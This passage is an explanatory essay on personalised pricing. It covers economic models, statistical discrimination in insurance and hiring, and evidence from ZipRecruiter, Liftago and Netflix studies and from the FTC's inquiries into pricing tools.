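All this assumes that every firm can personalise. A large online retailer may know far more about shoppers than the small shops it competes with. Rhodes and Zhou model a market where firms without data post their prices first and firms with data then make personal offers. When production costs are low and nearly everyone buys, consumers can do worse than if all the firms personalised or none did. The informed firms use low personal offers to win some people who would prefer a rival's product, and charge others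 more. In that case, making the informed firms share their data, or stopping them from personalising, could help consumers. When production costs are high, the outcome for consumers lies between what they would get if all the firms personalised and what they would get if none did.

In the longer run, personal pricing also affects how many firms enter a market. In this model, a new firm earns exactly the value it adds for customers, so the efficient number of firms enters. Competition passes the benefit on to consumers, unless the market has room for so few firms that they keep some of the profit.

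Both sides of the policy debate cite this work. The CCIA, a technology industry association, points to the result for markets where nearly everyone buys and says it applies well to groceries. But consumers fare worst in those same markets when some firms have more data than others, and a supermarket chain with a loyalty scheme has more data on its customers than a corner shop. The FTC calls the effects on consumers unclear, but adds that they are less likely to benefit as personalised pricing becomes more sophisticated, citing Rhodes and Zhou on unequal data. That claim goes further than Rhodes and Zhou's results, because they find that consumers gain in a market where everyone buys, even if all the firms know them perfectly.

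A regulator would also need to know what share of customers are captive, meaning that they will consider only one firm. According to *The Welfare Limits of Market Segmentation with Captive Consumers* (2026), competition authorities usually know less about this share than about overall demand, and it varies between parts of a market and over time.

### Customers who hide or reveal what they would pay

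Customers who know that a seller is tracking them may change what they do. Suppose the shop with five high-value and five low-value customers sells to each of them twice. It charges everyone $100 on the first visit. On the second visit, it charges $100 to people who bought before and $40 to everyone else. If customers don't expect this, the shop earns $500 and then $700, for a total of $1,200. Charging everyone $100 both times would earn $1,000.

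A high-value customer who does anticipate this will skip the first purchase, which gives her no surplus, and save $60 on the second. If all five do this, the shop earns only $400. To make them buy on the first visit, it would have to charge $40, but then the low-value customers would buy too and the shop couldn't tell the two groups apart. The shop would earn more by ignoring purchase history and charging $100 each time.

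Bergemann and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Alessandro Acquisti and Hal Varian on why people might conceal how much they would pay. Concealment protects people only if they know what the seller is doing and can hide easily, which browser fingerprinting makes harder.

*Strategy-proof Market Segmentation against Price Discrimination* (2026) studies the extreme case where customers can move between a monopolist's groups at no cost. No one then pays more than the uniform price, so no one is worse off. The split that gave consumers $180 shows how a group can keep its low price even when others are free to join. If one of the two people paying $100 joined the cheaper group, it would contain four high-value customers and five low-value ones. The seller would earn $400 from the group at a price of $100 and $360 at $40, so it would raise the price to $100, and the person who moved would gain nothing.

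Privacy laws often let people choose whether a firm may track them. Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2023), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, found that this all-or-nothing choice never helps a monopolist's customers and may hurt them. In the market with three high-value and seven low-value customers, everyone pays $40 if nobody reveals anything. Suppose three low-value customers agree to tracking. They still pay $40, but the seller's best price for the seven people who stay silent is now $100. The other four low-value customers must then reveal themselves to get the product, and the high-value customers lose their $180. Staying silent does not protect them, because the seller can guess that the people who stay silent are high-value customers.

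Customers do better if they can prove one fact without revealing everything. Suppose the most that each of 100 people would pay for a product is spread evenly from zero to $100, so a monopolist would charge $50. If people can prove that they would pay less than $50, the seller's best price for those who would pay between $25 and $50 is $25. Those who would pay between $12.50 and $25 can get a price of $12.50, and so on. Nobody pays more than before, and consumer surplus rises from $1,250 to about $1,670. A student card works similarly because the college vouches for one fact and the shop learns little else.

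Ali and colleagues found that when firms compete, customers can benefit even if their only choice is to reveal everything about their preferences or nothing. Customers with weak preferences between firms reveal them to every firm and get low offers. Customers who strongly prefer one firm hide that preference from it, so it charges them less than it would if it knew. Every customer can then do better than under uniform prices. The model assumes that customers control the data and that firms can verify what customers reveal. In an extension where firms already hold some data, customers can still get a better deal by disclosing more.

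### Rules for a seller that knows its customers

Economists have also recently studied rules milder than a ban. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, consider a monopolist that knows what each customer would pay but must offer two protected groups the same range of prices whenever they cost the same to serve. They show that the seller maximizes profit by matching each customer in one group with a customer in the other and charging both the same price.

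Suppose the groups are equally large and serving a customer costs nothing. If the seller matches someone who would pay $60 with someone who would pay $50, it charges both $50. Both buy, and the first pays $10 less than they would have been willing to. If it matches someone who would pay $100 with someone who would pay $20, it earns more by charging $100 and selling only to the first. The rule therefore helps some people who would pay a middling amount and prices out some who would pay little. The group that the law was meant to protect may gain more or less than the other. A stricter rule also requires the groups to buy equally often and to pay the same prices when they buy. It helps the group willing to pay more and hurts the group willing to pay less.

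Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, asks what a regulator should do if it can also tax or subsidise the monopolist but does not know the firm's costs. The best policy depends on adverse selection, where the customers willing to pay the most also cost the most to serve, as sick people do in health insurance. If the cost of serving customers rises less than proportionally with what they would pay, a uniform price with a suitable tax or subsidy is best.

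If costs rise faster than that, the regulator may do better to allow personal prices and return the tax to consumers. A firm that charges a uniform price always serves the keenest customers, and in such a market it has the most room to exaggerate the cost of serving them. With personal prices, it can instead serve customers who cost less to serve. The regulator would need the power to tax, and the FTC says it cannot even prohibit personalised pricing outright.

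No general theorem establishes whether a ban on personal prices would help consumers, or which ones. If the seller has perfect information, consumers gain $180 from a ban in the market with three high-value customers, but in the market with five they gain nothing and five people go without the product. To predict a ban's effect, a regulator would have to know how many people would buy at prices the firm is not charging.

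Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare*, partly solve this problem. They use only the prices and quantities sold before and after a monopolist starts to charge different prices, and assume that the firm chose its prices to earn as much as possible. Together, the data and this assumption limit how many people could have been willing to buy at other prices. In Pigou's case, for example, at most 62 people in the larger group could have been willing to pay $40, because with any more, the seller would have earned more by charging that group $40 instead of $50. The same reasoning puts consumers' overall loss between about $240 and $380, and the true figure is $300.

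In other cases the range includes both gains and losses, so the regulator needs more evidence. The method also assumes that demand stayed the same and that the firm once charged everyone a single price. Pricing experiments can supply better evidence, but only for the firms that run them.

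## Rational and irrational discrimination

Economic models usually assume that sellers want profit and read their data correctly, but real sellers may dislike some customers or believe false things about them. Rational discrimination, also called statistical discrimination, means treating people differently based on a group or trait that correctly predicts cost or demand on average. Irrational discrimination comes from dislike or false belief and lowers the firm's profit.

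### An insurance example

Suppose every driver belongs to group A or group B, and each claim costs an insurer $1,000. Each year, 10% of group A and 14% of group B make a claim. Leaving aside the insurer's other costs, annual premiums of $100 for group A and $140 for group B exactly cover the claims. An insurer that wrongly believes group B's rate is 20% charges drivers in group B $200.

A rival that knows the true rate can offer group B $150, win the mistaken insurer's customers and earn $10 on each. It would lose money at any price below $140. Competition can therefore remove the $60 overcharge caused by the mistake, but the $40 gap between the groups remains.

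Competition can even force insurers to charge the groups differently. Suppose the groups are equally large and one insurer charges everyone $120 because it considers that fairer. A rival offers group A $110, and group A's drivers switch. The first insurer keeps only group B, whose members pay $120 but cost $140 to insure.

Suppose half the drivers in group B, including Dana, have a 6% chance of a claim, and the other half have a 22% chance. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges Dana $140 a year even though she costs it an average of only $60. If a $30 tracking device can identify careful drivers, a rival can put one in Dana's car, charge her $100 and still earn $10. Once the careful drivers switch, everyone else in group B has to pay $220, including any careful driver who refuses the device to protect her privacy.

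### What prejudice costs the prejudiced

The economist Gary Becker treated prejudice as a taste, first in a 1957 book and later in an encyclopedia article, *Discrimination, Economic*. He measured its strength by how much money or other resources a person would give up to avoid employing, working with or buying from members of a group. An insurer that knows the true claim rate but will cover group B only at $200 acts as if each member cost it $60 more than she does. It gives up the profit it could have made on anyone willing to pay between $140 and $200.

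The harm to a group depends on its size and on how prejudice is spread among firms, as well as on the average level of prejudice. Becker observed that if a minority is small and a few employers have little prejudice, those employers can hire all of its members, and other employers' hostility hardly affects the members' pay. In the same way, if a few unprejudiced insurers can cover all of group B, its members pay $140. If group B is too large for those insurers, some members must buy from hostile ones.

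Becker also warned about rules that fix wages. If a union or an equal-pay law stops a minority's wages from falling, a prejudiced employer can reject its members without giving up cheaper labor. He cited a 1966 study by William Landes, which suggested that fair-employment laws in some US states had slightly raised both the earnings and the unemployment of minorities. A rule that made insurers charge both groups $120 would similarly give even an unprejudiced insurer a reason to refuse group B.

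### When competition fails to remove prejudice

A rival's lower price helps only the drivers who find it. Suppose half of all insurers are prejudiced and quote group B drivers $200, the other half quote them $150, and getting another quote costs a driver $20 in time and trouble. An unprejudiced insurer could then quote a group B driver $185, and she would do well to accept. Another quote has an even chance of saving her $35, so it is worth $17.50 on average, less than the $20 it costs. If every other insurer quoted $150, she would keep looking. The prejudiced insurers therefore make it possible for unprejudiced ones to charge her more. Personalised prices make this worse, because a driver who can't see what others pay may not suspect that she should shop around.

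Customers' prejudice can make discrimination profitable. Suppose a gym earns $40 a month from each member. Admitting ten people from a disliked group would bring in $400, but if 15 existing members left in protest, the gym would lose $600. A rival that admitted the group would put off the same members, so it could not drive the first gym out of business. The rival might survive by serving the people the first gym turns away, leaving the town with segregated gyms. Insurance customers rarely meet one another, so their prejudices matter less.

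A model fitted to the gym's records could not distinguish the members' prejudice from any other fact about demand. It would correctly predict that admitting the group loses money, so excluding the group would count as rational discrimination even though the reason for it is the members' dislike.

Economists disagree about how long prejudice can survive competition. Reynolds, in *Economic Theory and Racial Wage Differentials*, reviewed theories that attribute racial wage gaps to employers, employees, trade unions or customers, and concluded that none could explain such a gap, because employers who cared only about profit would hire the cheaper workers until it closed. Becker agreed that competition often weakens the effects of prejudice, but pointed out that discrimination persists, and sometimes flourishes, in competitive economies. He also noted that people in several countries had successfully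 asked their governments to protect them from the "unfair" competition of minorities, which they would have had little reason to do if competition did nothing to help minorities.

### Judging a person by the group's average

Phelps (1972), in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism*, showed that people can discriminate without dislike. An employer may use race or sex in place of facts about each applicant that would be expensive to collect. Phelps compared this employer to a traveller in a strange town who makes it a rule never to eat at the hotel. The hotel is sometimes the better choice, but the traveller believes it usually isn't, and checking every restaurant would take too long.

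Phelps's employer combines what it knows about the person with what it believes about the group:

predicted value = w × (value suggested by the person's record) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and rises as the record becomes more reliable. Suppose Dana's driving record suggests a 6% risk and w is one half. The insurer predicts a risk of 10% for her, halfway between 6% and group B's average of 14%, and charges $100. A driver in group A with an identical record has a predicted risk of 8% and pays $80. If the record were perfectly reliable, w would be 1 and the group would not affect the prediction.

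*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) explains that groups with the same average risk can also be treated unequally if records are less reliable for one of them. Suppose two groups of drivers both have an average risk of 12%, and a claim costs $1,000. The insurer estimates each driver's risk by combining the driver's record with the group average, giving the record a weight of one half in group A but only one quarter in group B. A driver whose record suggests a 6% risk then pays $90 in group A and $105 in group B, while one whose record suggests a 20% risk pays $160 in group A and $140 in group B. The groups pay the same on average, but careful drivers in group B pay more than equally careful drivers in group A.

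Poor records do more damage when a firm has to choose among applicants. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Bradford Cornell and Ivo Welch in which employers have better information about one group. Employers' predictions for members of the other group stay close to that group's average, so its members rarely rank first. As the number of applicants per job grows, the chance that the better-documented group gets every job approaches 100%. A landlord choosing one tenant from 200 applicants would have the same reason to favour people with long credit histories.

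### False beliefs without dislike

In Phelps's theory, the employer's belief could be false. He wrote that it might come from experience with the two groups or from prevailing beliefs about how people grow up. The insurer that charges group B $200 mistakenly believes that the group has a 20% claim rate, but it does not dislike the group.

An economist who knows that group B's true rate is 14% could easily misread such a case and attribute the other $60 to prejudice. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) shows that discrimination based on false beliefs can look like discrimination based on dislike, accurate statistics or a mixture of the two. The paper also reviews economic studies of discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and finds that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs.

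The right remedy depends on whether the insurer is mistaken or hostile. If a regulator publishes the true claim rate, a mistaken insurer has reason to cut its price to $140, while a hostile one may keep it at $200. A mistaken insurer that sells to few people in group B may be slow to learn the true rate on its own, because it sees few of their claims.

The economist William Spriggs saw the idea of statistical discrimination as an example of racism in economic theory, Quartz reported, because it implies that bigoted beliefs can come from observing real differences between groups. The review by Bohren and colleagues partly supports his objection, since it shows that economists rarely considered that the beliefs might be false. But some differences are real, as in the insurance example, and correcting false beliefs would not remove them.

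### Predictions that make themselves true

A belief can also be accurate because firms act on it. Kenneth Arrow proposed in 1973 that groups with identical abilities could end up with different skills if employers expected them to. In 1993, Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury developed this idea into a full model in which workers decide whether to get training and employers see only an imperfect test result.

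Suppose a job pays $9,000 more than the alternative. An employer gains $5,000 by giving it to a trained worker and loses $5,000 by giving it to an untrained one. A trained worker has a one-third chance of clearly passing the employer's test and otherwise gets an unclear result. An untrained worker has a one-third chance of an unclear result and otherwise fails. In both group A and group B, training costs $2,000 for 30% of people, $5,000 for 50% and $10,000 for 20%.

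Employers expect 80% of group A to be trained. If they are right, about 89% of the group's members with unclear results are trained, so hiring them is profitable. A worker in group A is then certain to get the job if she trains and has a one-third chance if she doesn't. Since the job is worth $9,000 to her, training is worth two-thirds of that, or $6,000. The 80% of workers whose training costs less than $6,000 therefore get trained.

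Employers expect only 30% of group B to be trained. If so, about 46% of its members with unclear results are trained, and employers reject everyone in the group with unclear results. Training then raises a worker's chance of getting the job from zero to one third. That increase is worth $3,000, so only the 30% who can train for $2,000 do so. Employers' expectations prove correct for both groups, even though the groups started out identical.

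Group B and its employers would gain if employers expected more of its workers, and group A would lose nothing. However, one employer can't bring this about alone, because workers base their decisions on what employers in general will do. A temporary hiring quota might help, but Fang and Moro report that in most such models unequal outcomes remain possible even when employers meet the quota. They also describe a later model, by Andrea Moro and Peter Norman, in which the two groups' interests conflict because more training in one group reduces the other group's reward for training.

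Refusing service can also make the belief behind the refusal look true. Gandy (2007), in *Race and Cumulative Disadvantage*, retells a story of Loury's about taxi drivers who believe that Black men are more likely than white men to rob them. Suppose 1,000 Black men hail taxis and 10 of them, or 1%, intend robbery. When drivers start passing Black men by, 600 of the honest men find other ways to travel. The 10 would-be robbers are now 2.5% of the 400 men still hailing, and the drivers' experience seems to justify their caution. Testing the belief fairly would require records from before the refusals began.

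### When the model predicts willingness to pay

In the insurance example, group B pays more because it costs more to insure. Suppose instead that both groups have a 10% claim rate, but group B's drivers compare fewer quotes. An insurer uses a model to calculate that it would earn the most by charging them $130. This is also rational discrimination, because the insurer has made no mistake and is not acting out of dislike for the group.

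A rival could still undercut the $130 price, because covering a driver in group B costs only $100. But group B's drivers rarely shop around, which is why the model set the price that high and why rivals don't force it down. Competition would remove this kind of rational discrimination if customers had more alternatives or used the ones they had.

Prejudice at some firms can make it profitable for an unprejudiced firm to charge the same people more. If half of all insurers refuse group B, its members have fewer alternatives and will pay more to an insurer that accepts them. An accurate model of their demand will therefore predict that a higher price is more profitable.

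An insurer can defend the $140 premium by saying that group A would otherwise have to pay for group B's claims. It can't defend the extra $30 this way, because here group B costs no more than group A. It also can't justify the $30 by pointing to discounts for people whom a uniform price would exclude, because a driver who pays $130 for lack of alternatives gets no discount.

A regulator who learns only that group B pays more can't tell whether the reason is cost, prejudice, a false belief or a lack of alternatives. Claims records would show how much of the difference comes from cost. To explain the rest, the regulator would need to know what the insurer believed and what its model was built to predict.

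### Whether accuracy makes it fair

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended generalisation in his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. As Gandy summarises him, a group's average helps predict what a member will do, even if the groups differ only slightly and few members have the trait. Hinsch's *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* makes a similar case for credit scoring. People constantly infer what they can't see from what they can. Someone who has been attacked by dogs several times expects more attacks, and women who have met discrimination from employers can reasonably expect to meet it again.

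Dana might reply that she deserves to be treated as an individual, and that the insurer is charging her for other people's crashes. But no insurer can observe her personal chance of a crash. Even if the insurer fitted a tracker and charged her $60 plus the cost of the device, that price would come from a group average, for drivers who brake gently and rarely speed. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has defended a more modest claim, that a decision-maker should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has chosen to live. Pricing by tracker meets this demand better than pricing by group membership, since Dana chooses how she drives. But she would have to let the insurer watch her drive, so her claim to individual treatment conflicts with her claim to privacy.

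Schauer himself accepted limits on generalisation, because people tend to rely too much on race and sex, which are easy to see, and mostly use them to exclude others. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, took the case for limits further in a 2010 article on "rational discrimination". His main concern is that disadvantages accumulate. *Coming to Terms with Chance*, his 2009 book, describes how bad luck early in life raises the chance of later hardship. A child from a segregated neighbourhood may go to a worse school and then get a worse job, and each step lowers the score that a lender or landlord later calculates. Each refusal then makes another more likely, even if every score is accurate.

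Gandy (2011), in *Consumer Protection in Cyberspace*, argues that people have little defence against groups that firms create by statistical analysis. Older Americans know they belong to a group and have a powerful lobby, but shoppers who choose fast delivery and buy infant formula may not know that a firm has grouped them, and nobody campaigns for them. A customer who could dispute a record of an unpaid bill can hardly dispute a prediction that she will fail to pay the next one. Gandy therefore looks beyond privacy rules to the kind of regulation that governs unsafe products and pollution. If such limits stop insurers from using an accurate predictor, low-risk customers pay more.

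Gardner argues in *Discrimination* that people should sometimes ignore even a valid reason for putting someone at a disadvantage, and that society and the law have to choose which reasons to exclude. Courts in the United States and the EU have excluded some accurate statistics about men and women in this way. If Gardner is right, a firm can't justify a price merely by showing that its model predicts well. But the argument doesn't settle which predictors the law should exclude.

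The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman has proposed two ways to choose. In a 2008 book she argued that different treatment is wrong when it demeans people, or treats them as having less moral worth than others. Whether it does so depends on history and social context, and the firm's intentions do not settle it. A surcharge on red cars demeans nobody, while a restaurant that sends customers of one race to a back room demeans them even if the food is the same. This test works less well for personalised prices. If nobody knows that drivers in group B pay more, it is hard to say whether the price demeans them, but they still lose the money.

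In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) considers whether past injustice limits how firms may treat its victims today. Suppose a life insurer charges a woman more because her husband has attacked her. The premium may accurately reflect her risk, but it makes her pay for a wrong that someone else did to her. Her case is clear because the insurer knows about the attack. Most predictors, such as income and address, reflect past injustice for only some people, and a firm can rarely tell which people. A rule against using any of these predictors would leave firms with very few.

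Other philosophers look to the harm that discrimination causes. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that wrongful discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off than they would have been in some suitable alternative without it. Whether Dana's $140 premium harms her then depends on the alternative. It costs her $20 more than a uniform premium of $120 would, but she is better off than if the insurer refused group B altogether. Since accurate premiums also save each driver in group A $20, someone who objects to them has to explain why group B's loss matters more, perhaps because its members are poorer. Harm to others can count as well. If some drivers can't afford $140 and drive uninsured, the people they injure may get no compensation.

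Harm can also build up from choices that each look acceptable. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, discusses people who choose where to live partly out of mild racial preference. Together they may cause great harm, but he notes that on some moral views none of them need have acted wrongly. A legislature could likewise restrict accurate premiums without accusing any insurer of wrongdoing. If it required a uniform premium of $120, Dana would save $20 and still pay twice what she costs the insurer.

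## Evidence from inside firms: pricing experiments and company documents

Theory does not settle how much a real seller gains from personal prices or how many of its customers pay more. The answers are in firms' own records, which researchers have seen when a firm let them run an experiment or shared its data. The FTC has also used its legal powers to demand them.

### Random prices at a recruitment website

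In 2015 the recruitment website ZipRecruiter was reconsidering its prices. Job seekers used it for free, while small employers paid $99 a month to advertise jobs and receive suitable CVs. The firm let two economists, Dubé and Misra, test other prices on new customers. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022) reports the results.

Between 28 August and 29 September, 7,867 small employers reached ZipRecruiter's payment page. ZipRecruiter showed each employer one of ten monthly prices, chosen at random. The table gives the results for seven of those prices, and its last column multiplies each price by the share of employers who subscribed at it.

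| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospect |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $59 | 27% | $16 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $299 | 13% | $39 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

ZipRecruiter had been charging far too little. Doubling the price to $199 reduced the number of new subscribers by only a quarter. An extra subscriber costs almost nothing to serve, so nearly all the added revenue was profit. Customers who paid more tended to cancel sooner, but the ranking of prices by profit stayed much the same over four months.

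Before they saw a price, employers answered questions about their business and the job, such as the state, whether the job was full-time and what benefits it offered. Dubé and Misra turned 12 of these answers into 133 yes-or-no variables, without using cookies or other tracking. They then fitted a logistic demand curve in which each variable could change both an employer's interest in the service and sensitivity to price.

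That gave the model 266 possible weights for fewer than 8,000 employers. A model that used them all would have picked up many accidental patterns. To prevent this, Dubé and Misra used LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. They repeated the fit 100 times, each time randomly changing how much each employer counted. The resulting versions kept between 58 and 188 weights. For each employer, they chose the price with the highest average profit across the versions, so that no single fit determined the price.

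The best uniform price was $327. According to the model, it would bring in $39.01 per prospect, 55% more than the $25.09 expected at $99. Personal prices, which ranged from $126 to $6,292 with a median of $277, would bring in $46.57 per prospect, 19% more than at the best uniform price and 86% more than at $99.

The 19% gain is doubtful because about a quarter of the personal prices were above $399, the highest price in ZipRecruiter's test. The model could only extrapolate how employers would react to a price of $1,000 or more. The firm's managers said they were unlikely to go above $499, mainly because they feared losing customers' goodwill. With prices capped at $499, the predicted gain over the best uniform price fell to 8%.

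### Testing the model on new customers

From 27 October to 17 November, ZipRecruiter tried the model's prices on about 5,300 small employers who had not taken part in the first test. It randomly assigned each employer to a price of $99, a price of $249 or a personal price of no more than $499. Managers chose $249 as the uniform price because it was close to what others in the industry charged, and the model predicted that it would earn only slightly less profit than $327.

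The firm earned $22.57 per prospect at a price of $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personal prices. The model had predicted $41.05 for personal prices, so it forecast new customers' behaviour well.

The evidence that personal prices beat a good uniform price is weaker. Personal prices earned 10% more than a uniform price of $249, but the difference had a p-value of 0.069. If the two schemes were equally profitable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to personal prices about 7% of the time. Economists usually want that figure to be below 5%.

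Most of the gain came from charging everyone more, which required no personal data. Moving from $99 to personal prices earned ZipRecruiter about $19 more per prospect, and charging everyone $249 accounted for $15 of that. The firm raised its standard price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there until at least May 2021.

### Who would have paid more

Personal prices would have been lower than a uniform price of $327 for 63% of employers. But total consumer surplus would have fallen by 25%, because the employers who valued the service most would have paid much more or gone without it. Employers would have lost about $24 per prospect, while ZipRecruiter would have gained less than $8. When Dubé and Misra replaced LASSO with a neural network, they still found that total surplus fell and most employers gained, but the estimates of surplus were less extreme.

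The $499 cap would have prevented most of this loss. With the cap, consumer surplus was 2% lower than at $327, and the firm still earned 8% more.

These results depend heavily on comparing the personal prices with a uniform price of $327. Dubé and Misra chose $327 because they expected a maturing firm to find its most profitable uniform price eventually. But ZipRecruiter never charged that much. Compared with the $249 it adopted, the capped personal prices would have lowered consumer surplus by 11%. Most employers would also have paid more than $249, since the median personal price was $277. Every employer in the first test would have paid more than the original $99.

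A regulator that wants to know whether personal prices harm customers has to decide what the firm would charge if it didn't personalize prices. The firm's records can help estimate that price but can't show it directly, and a firm under investigation has an incentive to argue that it would be high.

Small companies hiring part-time staff were the most likely to get a lower price, while larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits were the most likely to pay more. Dubé and Misra therefore also tried measures of welfare that give extra weight to customers with little surplus. Suppose personal prices raise one customer's surplus from $10 to $20 and cut another's from $190 to $130. The ordinary average falls from $100 to $75, but the geometric mean, here the square root of the two surpluses multiplied together, rises from about $44 to $51.

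Under ZipRecruiter's uncapped personal prices, the ordinary average of customer surplus fell by 25%, but the geometric mean rose by 1%. The harmonic mean, which gives even more weight to customers with little surplus, rose by 39%. These increases make personal prices look fairer only if customers with little surplus deserve extra help. That is doubtful here, since an employer may get little surplus from a recruitment website simply because it has other ways to find staff.

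### Restricting the data

Dubé and Misra also simulated laws limiting which answers ZipRecruiter could use. They sorted the variables into six groups, such as state, job category and benefits, and calculated prices for 62 combinations of the groups. Every combination was more profitable than the $327 uniform price and left employers as a whole worse off, by between 13% and about 30%.

Consumers sometimes lost more when the firm used less data. When the firm could use only the answers about benefits, consumer surplus was almost $1 per prospect lower than when it could also use the type of company and the number of jobs on offer. Allowing it to use the state or the job category, however, reduced surplus. Bergemann and colleagues had shown in theory that more data can help or hurt customers, and both happened at this firm. A regulator would have needed a demand model like the one Dubé and Misra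 built to know in advance which answers to forbid.

Personal pricing is easier with ZipRecruiter's customers than with ordinary shoppers. They are businesses, which are used to negotiated prices. They could see a price only after registering, so they could not easily compare it with what others paid. An employer that lied about its job to get a discount would have received less suitable CVs. Dubé and Misra note that they did not study competition or public backlash, either of which could reduce the gain.

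### Cab rides in Prague

*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) uses customers' choices to simulate personal prices that the seller never charged. In Prague, the app Liftago typically asks four nearby taxi drivers to bid for each ride a passenger requests. The passenger sees each driver's price, waiting time, car and rating, and picks one or none. A passenger who pays $2 more for a taxi that comes five minutes sooner shows that five minutes are worth at least $2 to her.

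The data covered 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids. Because many passengers used the app repeatedly, Buchholz and colleagues could estimate how much each would pay to wait less. The average was $13.21 an hour, and the top quarter of passengers would pay about 3.5 times as much as the bottom quarter. Most of the variation came from lasting differences between people that the time and place of the ride did not explain.

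At the time of the study, Liftago let drivers compete on price and kept 10% of the winning bid. The researchers first simulated what would happen if Liftago set fares and drivers' pay itself, without using data about individual passengers. In the simulation, consumer surplus fell by 36% and drivers' profits by 74%. The share of requests in which the passenger turned down every offer rose from 36% to 49%.

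They then let the simulated platform use each passenger's history. Consumer surplus fell by a further 2.5% from the previous step, although 62.5% of passengers gained. Those who cared least about price paid more, and their losses outweighed the others' gains. Lower fares for price-sensitive passengers led to more rides, so drivers' profits rose by 11%. The combined gains of passengers, drivers and the platform rose by 5.2%.

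So most of the harm to passengers came from ending the competition between drivers, which requires no personal data. A ban on personal prices would leave that harm in place. A milder option for the platform was to show every passenger the same menu, with higher prices for faster rides. This raised its profit by 0.9% over uniform pricing, about two-thirds of the gain it could get from knowing how much each passenger minded waiting, and it also benefited consumers.

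The simulation relies on choices that passengers made when those choices had no effect on later fares. If Liftago started to personalise fares, some passengers might hide their impatience by choosing slower taxis, and the platform would earn less than in the simulation.

### Browsing histories and Netflix

ZipRecruiter used what customers told it, and Liftago used data from its own app. In *Personalized Price Discrimination Using Big Data* (2016), the economist Benjamin Shiller studied what a firm could learn from customers' behaviour elsewhere on the web. He used a commercial panel of 61,312 computer users from 2006, when Netflix rented out DVDs by post. The panel recorded their demographics and visits to 4,788 popular websites.

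For most users, the data did not directly show whether they subscribed to Netflix, so Shiller assumed that those who averaged more than two pages per visit to its website were subscribers. This gave a subscription rate of 15.75%, close to his estimate of 16.7% for American households with internet access. He fitted a model to 56,312 users and held out the other 5,000 to check that it had not merely fitted chance patterns.

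Shiller (2020) estimated that personal prices based on browsing would have raised Netflix's profit by 12.99%, compared with 0.25% for prices based only on demographics such as age, income and household size. In the 2016 draft of the paper, these estimates were 14.55% and 0.30%. In the draft's estimates, some customers would have paid almost twice as much as others for the same plan, and total consumer surplus would have fallen by 1.79%.

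In the draft model, recommended prices were higher for people who visited Amazon or Wikipedia. Few subscribers would guess this, and even fewer would stop using Wikipedia to get a cheaper DVD plan. A customer can hide one revealing purchase much more easily than she can change her browsing on thousands of websites.

To estimate profits, Shiller assumed that Netflix had already chosen the most profitable prices. Netflix's prices did not change during the period, so he could not measure how subscribers responded to price. He instead inferred the demand that would make those prices the most profitable. However, a firm's prices can be far from the most profitable ones. ZipRecruiter, for example, was charging $99 when its best uniform price was about $327. Shiller's comparison between browsing and demographics is probably more reliable than either profit figure, because both figures rely on the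 same assumption.

Personal pricing may remain profitable under privacy rules against tracking, though Shiller's results might suggest otherwise. ZipRecruiter's model worked without tracking, using answers that customers had to give anyway. Shiller also simulated two rules intended to prevent price gouging and found that they would bring consumers modest improvements at best.

These simulations and tests do not show what firms do when no economist is involved. A 2026 article in *Production and Operations Management*, by Shanshan Quan and colleagues, examines how platforms behave and whether they comply with regulation. It combines a field experiment with a natural experiment, which uses a change that researchers did not arrange, such as a new law. According to a summary by Elmachtoub and colleagues, the article found that price discrimination grew when more consumer data was available and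 that regulation reduced it. This suggests that rules can change how firms set prices even when customers can't see what others pay.

### What the FTC learned from suppliers of pricing tools

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to provide information about personal pricing. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies were intermediaries, which supply shops with pricing software, data or advice.

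In January 2025 the FTC published the first findings from its staff, based on documents from six intermediaries that supply pricing tools: Mastercard, Accenture, PROS, Bloomreach, Revionics and McKinsey. The documents showed that the tools could draw on a shopper's location, demographics, browsing and purchases, as well as the time of day and whether the shopper was buying online or in a shop. Some could track mouse movements or the products a shopper had put in an online basket but not bought. The tools could change a price, offer a discount or choose which products to display first. Together the intermediaries had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops.

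The FTC publishes information from such studies only in aggregated or anonymous form, to protect companies' trade secrets. The findings therefore describe no real customers or prices, and all the staff's examples are hypothetical. In one, a cosmetics company aims promotions at people with particular skin types and skin tones. Skin tone is closely related to race, so this example raises questions of discrimination as well as price, but readers can't tell whether any company has targeted promotions this way.

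Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, went further than the evidence when she said the findings showed that retailers "frequently use people's personal information to set targeted, tailored prices". A supplier's documents can show what its software can do, but a shop may buy the software for another purpose, such as setting one price for each store. The FTC did not say how many of the 250 clients used personal data to set prices. In a blog post the same day, its staff called surveillance pricing "still relatively nascent".

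The commissioners voted 3–2 to let the staff publish the first summaries while the study was still under way. Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Holyoak had voted to start the study, so her dissent was not an objection to investigating the practice.

The staff separately reviewed published research and news reports without using any confidential information from the study, so that review is not further evidence of what the intermediaries' documents contained.

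### Orders to nine sellers, and what firms deny

On 28 October 2026, two months after proposing its policy on undisclosed personal prices, the FTC sent orders to companies that sell to the public: the airlines Delta, United and JetBlue, the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft, the delivery companies DoorDash and Instacart, and the retailers Target and Walmart. The FTC called this its "Personalized Pricing and Compensation Inquiry", so it concerns pay as well as prices. In January 2025 it had already asked the public whether companies were using surveillance pricing tools to set the pay of gig workers and employees.

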